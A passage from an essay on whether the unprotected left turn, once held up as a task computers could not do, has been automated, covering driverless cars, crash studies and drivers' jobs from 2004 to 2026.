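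Susskind objects to the idea that machines infer people's tacit rules. In his view, many new systems follow rules that do not resemble human ones. His best example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. In the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which experts had long considered an awful move, and it won. Susskind concludes that tacit knowledge is "the wrong constraint", because it limits only machines that must work the way people do. He proposes asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning whether anyone can compose a routine that lets a machine do it, by whatever method.

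The cars of 2007 support Susskind's main point, since Boss did not judge gaps the way people do. But Susskind's examples are all systems that derive their rules from data, whereas Boss's engineers wrote its rule for judging gaps by hand. For the same reason, Boss does not fit Autor's account of machines that infer rules from human examples.

Recognizing a pedestrian is closer to Autor's example of recognizing a chair. No list of features is enough to identify one, so a program has to learn from examples that people have labeled. Susskind could still reply that the rule the program finds may not be the one people use.

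Susskind's criticism applies less to Levy and Murnane than to Autor, whom he quotes as saying that a programmer must make the machine "precisely simulate" the steps of a task. The footnote on cash machines in the 2003 article had already allowed for other methods, as had Levy and Murnane's inductive rules. Susskind's own concept of a "routinisable" task would also have been little help in 2004. To know whether the left turn was routinisable, an economist would have had to know whether someone could find a routine for it, which was the question Levy and Murnane had tried to answer.

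### What Levy and Murnane said later

Nine years after their book, Levy and Murnane kept their theory but changed the example in *Dancing with Robots* (2013), a report for the think tank Third Way. In the new example, a softball rolls into the street. A laser-based collision avoidance system detects a ball three and a half inches across, which is not a hazard in itself, but an experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after it.

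This objection differs from the one in 2004. Drivers cannot fully explain how they judge a gap, but anyone can tell a programmer that children chase balls. The difficulty is that people know thousands of such facts, each too obvious for anyone to think of listing. Levy and Murnane had moved from a skill that drivers use at every busy intersection to knowledge they need only occasionally. That made it a better objection to driverless operation, since an empty car has no safety driver to handle the rare cases.

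They also wrote that Google's car had "simplified its job" by carrying hand-edited maps of the limited number of roads where Google was testing it, along with a human driver for emergencies. Autor made much the same point a year later. Levy and Murnane no longer mentioned the left turn in describing the hard end of their scale of tasks, where they now put car repair and moving furniture into an apartment alongside the legal brief. But they still listed "safely driving a truck" as nonroutine manual work, and they repeated their 2005 prediction that computerization should have little effect on the share of the workforce doing such work.

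Levy later changed his emphasis. In *Computers and populism*, Levy (2018) asked whether job losses from artificial intelligence would help populist politicians, and he included autonomous long-distance trucks among three technologies aimed at blue-collar and clerical jobs. The Russell Sage Foundation, which had given him a grant, said he was looking five to seven years ahead. This outlook is hard to reconcile with the 2013 prediction about truck drivers. It is less clear that he had changed his mind about the left turn, since a long-distance truck spends most of its time on highways, where it rarely has to cross oncoming traffic.

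## What happened to driving and to drivers, 2013 to 2026

When Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that truck driving would soon be automated, Google's cars still carried safety drivers. Carmakers then missed the dates they set for operating without safety drivers. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, planned to open a driverless taxi service in 2019 but postponed it that summer.

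Unprotected left turns were one of the difficulties. In August 2018, Amir Efrati reported in The Information that test vans from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had trouble with many of these turns around Phoenix. Robots had made such turns in DARPA's contest eleven years earlier. Engineers can make a rule like Boss's safer by requiring a longer gap, but in steady traffic a long enough gap may never come. If they accept a shorter one, they risk a close call like Junior's in 2007.

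*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two crashes that set the industry back. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programs shut down. In 2020, sixteen years after Levy and Murnane's book, Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix, with nobody at the wheel. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

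### The scale of driverless services in 2026

InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that Waymo gave 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, twice as many as in April 2025, and operated in ten markets. In November 2026 the company still put its volume at more than half a million trips a week, but ridership had probably grown since March. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimates that Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026 and 6 million by November 24. It counts 15 cities with Waymo service by late October.

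Total miles are a poor measure of passenger travel, though. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed filings with California's regulator, which show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Waymo drove 47.9 percent of its miles in the state without a rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second.

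In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, about as many as Waymo had reported that April. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, but it was not strictly driverless at first because an employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor the car.

### From a gap rule to learned models

In 2007, Boss's rule for turning left assumed that an oncoming car would keep its speed. Newer systems learn much more of the driving task from data, across three stages that engineers call perception, prediction and planning.

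A neural network used for perception learns to recognize pedestrians, cyclists and signals from recordings in which people have marked them, so no programmer has to describe what a person about to step off the curb looks like. The Federal Highway Administration's list of a driver's subtasks lacked that description.

Driving software now predicts how other road users will move instead of assuming that they will hold a constant speed. *MotionLM* (2023), by Seff, Cera and colleagues at Waymo, breaks each road user's path into a series of small moves and predicts each move from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. It predicts the moves of several road users together. For example, in one possible future an oncoming car slows and another car turns in front of it, and in a second the turning car waits.

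The planner then chooses what the car itself should do. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, in *ChauffeurNet* (2018), trained a network at Waymo on 30 million examples of human driving and found that imitation alone was not enough. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane or nearly hit something, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The researchers added artificial examples of such mistakes and penalized the network for collisions and leaving the road.

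In Levy and Murnane's terms, most of this is inductive rules, estimated from past cases. Driving has moved into the middle column of their 2005 figure, alongside predicting mortgage defaults. The recordings captured human skill without anyone having to put it into words, as Autor had expected. But the *ChauffeurNet* researchers also had to add explicit penalties, such as one for hitting another car, and these look more like deductive rules.

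### Crashes at intersections

Teoh and colleagues carried out the best recent independent comparison of driverless and human driving for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. The study covered Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024 and left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

Their main difficulty was that crashes are reported differently for driverless cars and human drivers. Operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while people often do not call the police about a dented bumper. So the three researchers read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

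| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| T-bone and angle | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

T-bone and angle crashes, in which one vehicle typically hits another from the side, are the closest category to a failed left turn. Waymo had 23 of them. The category also includes crashes in which somebody else ran a red light, and the researchers thought the Waymo car was clearly the main contributor in only 5 of the 64 crashes of all types. The injury figure somewhat overstates Waymo's safety, because nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty.

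Waymo's advantage also varied by city. Its crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was slightly higher than the human rate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. If that reflects where the cars drove, they had an easier task, because a car turning left needs less distance from oncoming traffic when that traffic is slow.

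Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, addresses the turn more directly by looking at crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. Jang used a language model to sort the federal incident reports by crash type and compared the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes involving such a turn was much smaller for driverless cars, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the share for human drivers.

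That is encouraging but not conclusive. The comparison uses shares of crashes rather than crash rates, and either vehicle may have been the one turning. Jang could not measure how accurately the language model recognized this type of crash. A check that did not rely on the model counted every crash that involved a left turn or U-turn. In most comparisons, the driverless cars' share of these crashes was still lower, at 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. But after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate, the driverless share was 1.24 times the human share. A fleet could also have a low share because it avoids left turns, as Junior's route planner sometimes did in 2007.

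Jang reports that an earlier study, by contrast, found automated vehicles about twice as likely as human drivers to have an accident while turning (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). Its data mixed self-driving cars with cars that only assist a driver, so the result is weak evidence about Waymo in particular.

Waymo itself reports the most favorable figures. It counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections in 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and estimates that average human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. This is a 96 percent reduction, compared with the 61 percent that Teoh and colleagues found for T-bone and angle crashes of every severity. Waymo counts only crashes with injuries, and it raises the human figure to allow for injuries not reported to the police. It also publishes the identifiers of the federal reports it uses, so outsiders can check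 the selection.

These numbers have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Waymo's cars very probably handle intersections more safely than the average driver on the streets where they operate.

### What still stops the cars

Waymo's cars still depend on preparation. Before launching in Germany, the company planned to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). The cars therefore still need Autor's "invisible tracks", but Waymo now prepares new areas quickly. In October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

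Remote staff also still help Waymo's cars. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 at which they assisted a car, or about one every 200 miles. At a typical city pace, that is perhaps once every ten to fifteen hours of driving. Storms in the Bay Area stopped the service altogether from November 23 to 25.

The most serious setback of 2026 came on freeways, where cars do not turn left across traffic. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. On November 5, three of the cars had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already halted freeway rides in May over similar incidents and resumed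 them in late July. After the ban, it paused freeway rides in every market but kept its cars running on city streets.

Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once because they entered closed freeway lanes and once because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In 2014 Autor had named an unexpected detour and a police officer directing traffic as situations in which Google's car needed its human operator, and these were still the weak points twelve years later. Levy and Murnane worried in 2013 about a child running after a ball. In a roughly similar case, the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

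### Trucks

The driver in Levy and Murnane's example drove a truck, and trucks reached driverless operation later than taxis and on a much smaller scale. Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it moved an observer into the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora said the software did not need one. By October 2025 Aurora had added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso and had driven about 100,000 miles without a human driving. At its pace of late November 2026, Waymo's fleet covers 100,000 miles in about three hours. Another company, Kodiak, had been running trucks with empty cabs on private roads in West Texas oil fields since around the start of 2025.

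These routes avoid most of what made Levy and Murnane's example hard. A truck that runs between depots near a highway spends hours in lanes where all the traffic goes one way. A truck delivering to city shops has to turn across oncoming traffic repeatedly, and because it is long and accelerates slowly, it needs a far larger gap than a car does. The driver must then find somewhere to stop and get the goods inside. The success of Waymo's cars is good evidence that software could manage these turns in a truck too, but as of late 2025 neither Aurora nor Kodiak was making city deliveries without a driver.

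### What happened to drivers' jobs

Levy and Murnane's second prediction, that computerization would have little effect on the share of the workforce in jobs like truck driving, has held up well so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million heavy-truck drivers on employers' payrolls in May 2004, about the same number in May 2013, and about 2.1 million in May 2024. These drivers held 1.2 percent of all the jobs in the survey in 2004 and 2013, and 1.3 percent in 2024.

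Levy and Murnane expected drivers to keep their jobs because nobody could program a computer to drive in traffic. Drivers did keep their jobs, but partly for a different reason. In the last few years of the period, some cars were driving themselves on city streets, but hardly any trucks were. The figures therefore cannot show what will happen to truckers if driverless trucks become common.

Taxi drivers are a better test, because driverless cars already compete with them, but official figures cover them badly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs at about 190,000 in 2004 and 230,000 in 2012. Uber and Lyft then drew in large numbers of contractors, often part-time, whom the payroll survey leaves out because they are self-employed. Any effect of robotaxis since 2020 is hard to separate from the much larger effect of Uber and Lyft.

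Ride counts give a sense of scale. Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026. If a driver completes 20 rides in a full shift, an assumption made only for illustration, that is a day's work for about 2,500 drivers. The loss to drivers could be smaller, since some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. Drivers may also first notice the competition as longer waits between fares, which would reduce their pay without changing job counts. Even so, 2,500 shifts a day is a real loss of work for drivers in California, where Waymo does most of its business, though it is a very small part of the national labor market.

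Frey and Osborne were less accurate about timing. They expected computers to replace most workers in transportation and logistics, perhaps within a decade or two, and two decades would end in 2033. But "soon" was wrong for truck driving, because eleven years after they wrote it, the United States had about 30 percent more heavy-truck drivers.

Frey and Osborne were also wrong about what would stay difficult. They had counted persuasion among the skills that protected an occupation, but Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Meanwhile, truckers, whose jobs Frey and Osborne had rated at high risk, were still driving. However, the experiments tested only persuasion, and a salesperson's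 job involves more than that. The forecast for truckers shows how far automating a skill can be from automating a whole occupation.

### The legal brief and the first diagnosis

Besides the left turn, the tasks that Levy and Murnane thought rules could not capture in 2005 included writing a legal brief and a doctor's first meeting with a patient. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which law students worked faster with AI on five of six legal tasks, although one of the two tools introduced some invented material. This fits the 2003 article's prediction that computers would make lawyers more productive. AI has gone further in diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the company's system, by asking questions and ordering tests, reached the right diagnosis in 83 percent of very hard cases, against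 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent against their 47. The cases were simulated, so neither the system nor the physicians had to notice a patient who broke off a sentence or would not meet their eyes, the part of the job that Levy and Murnane had singled out.
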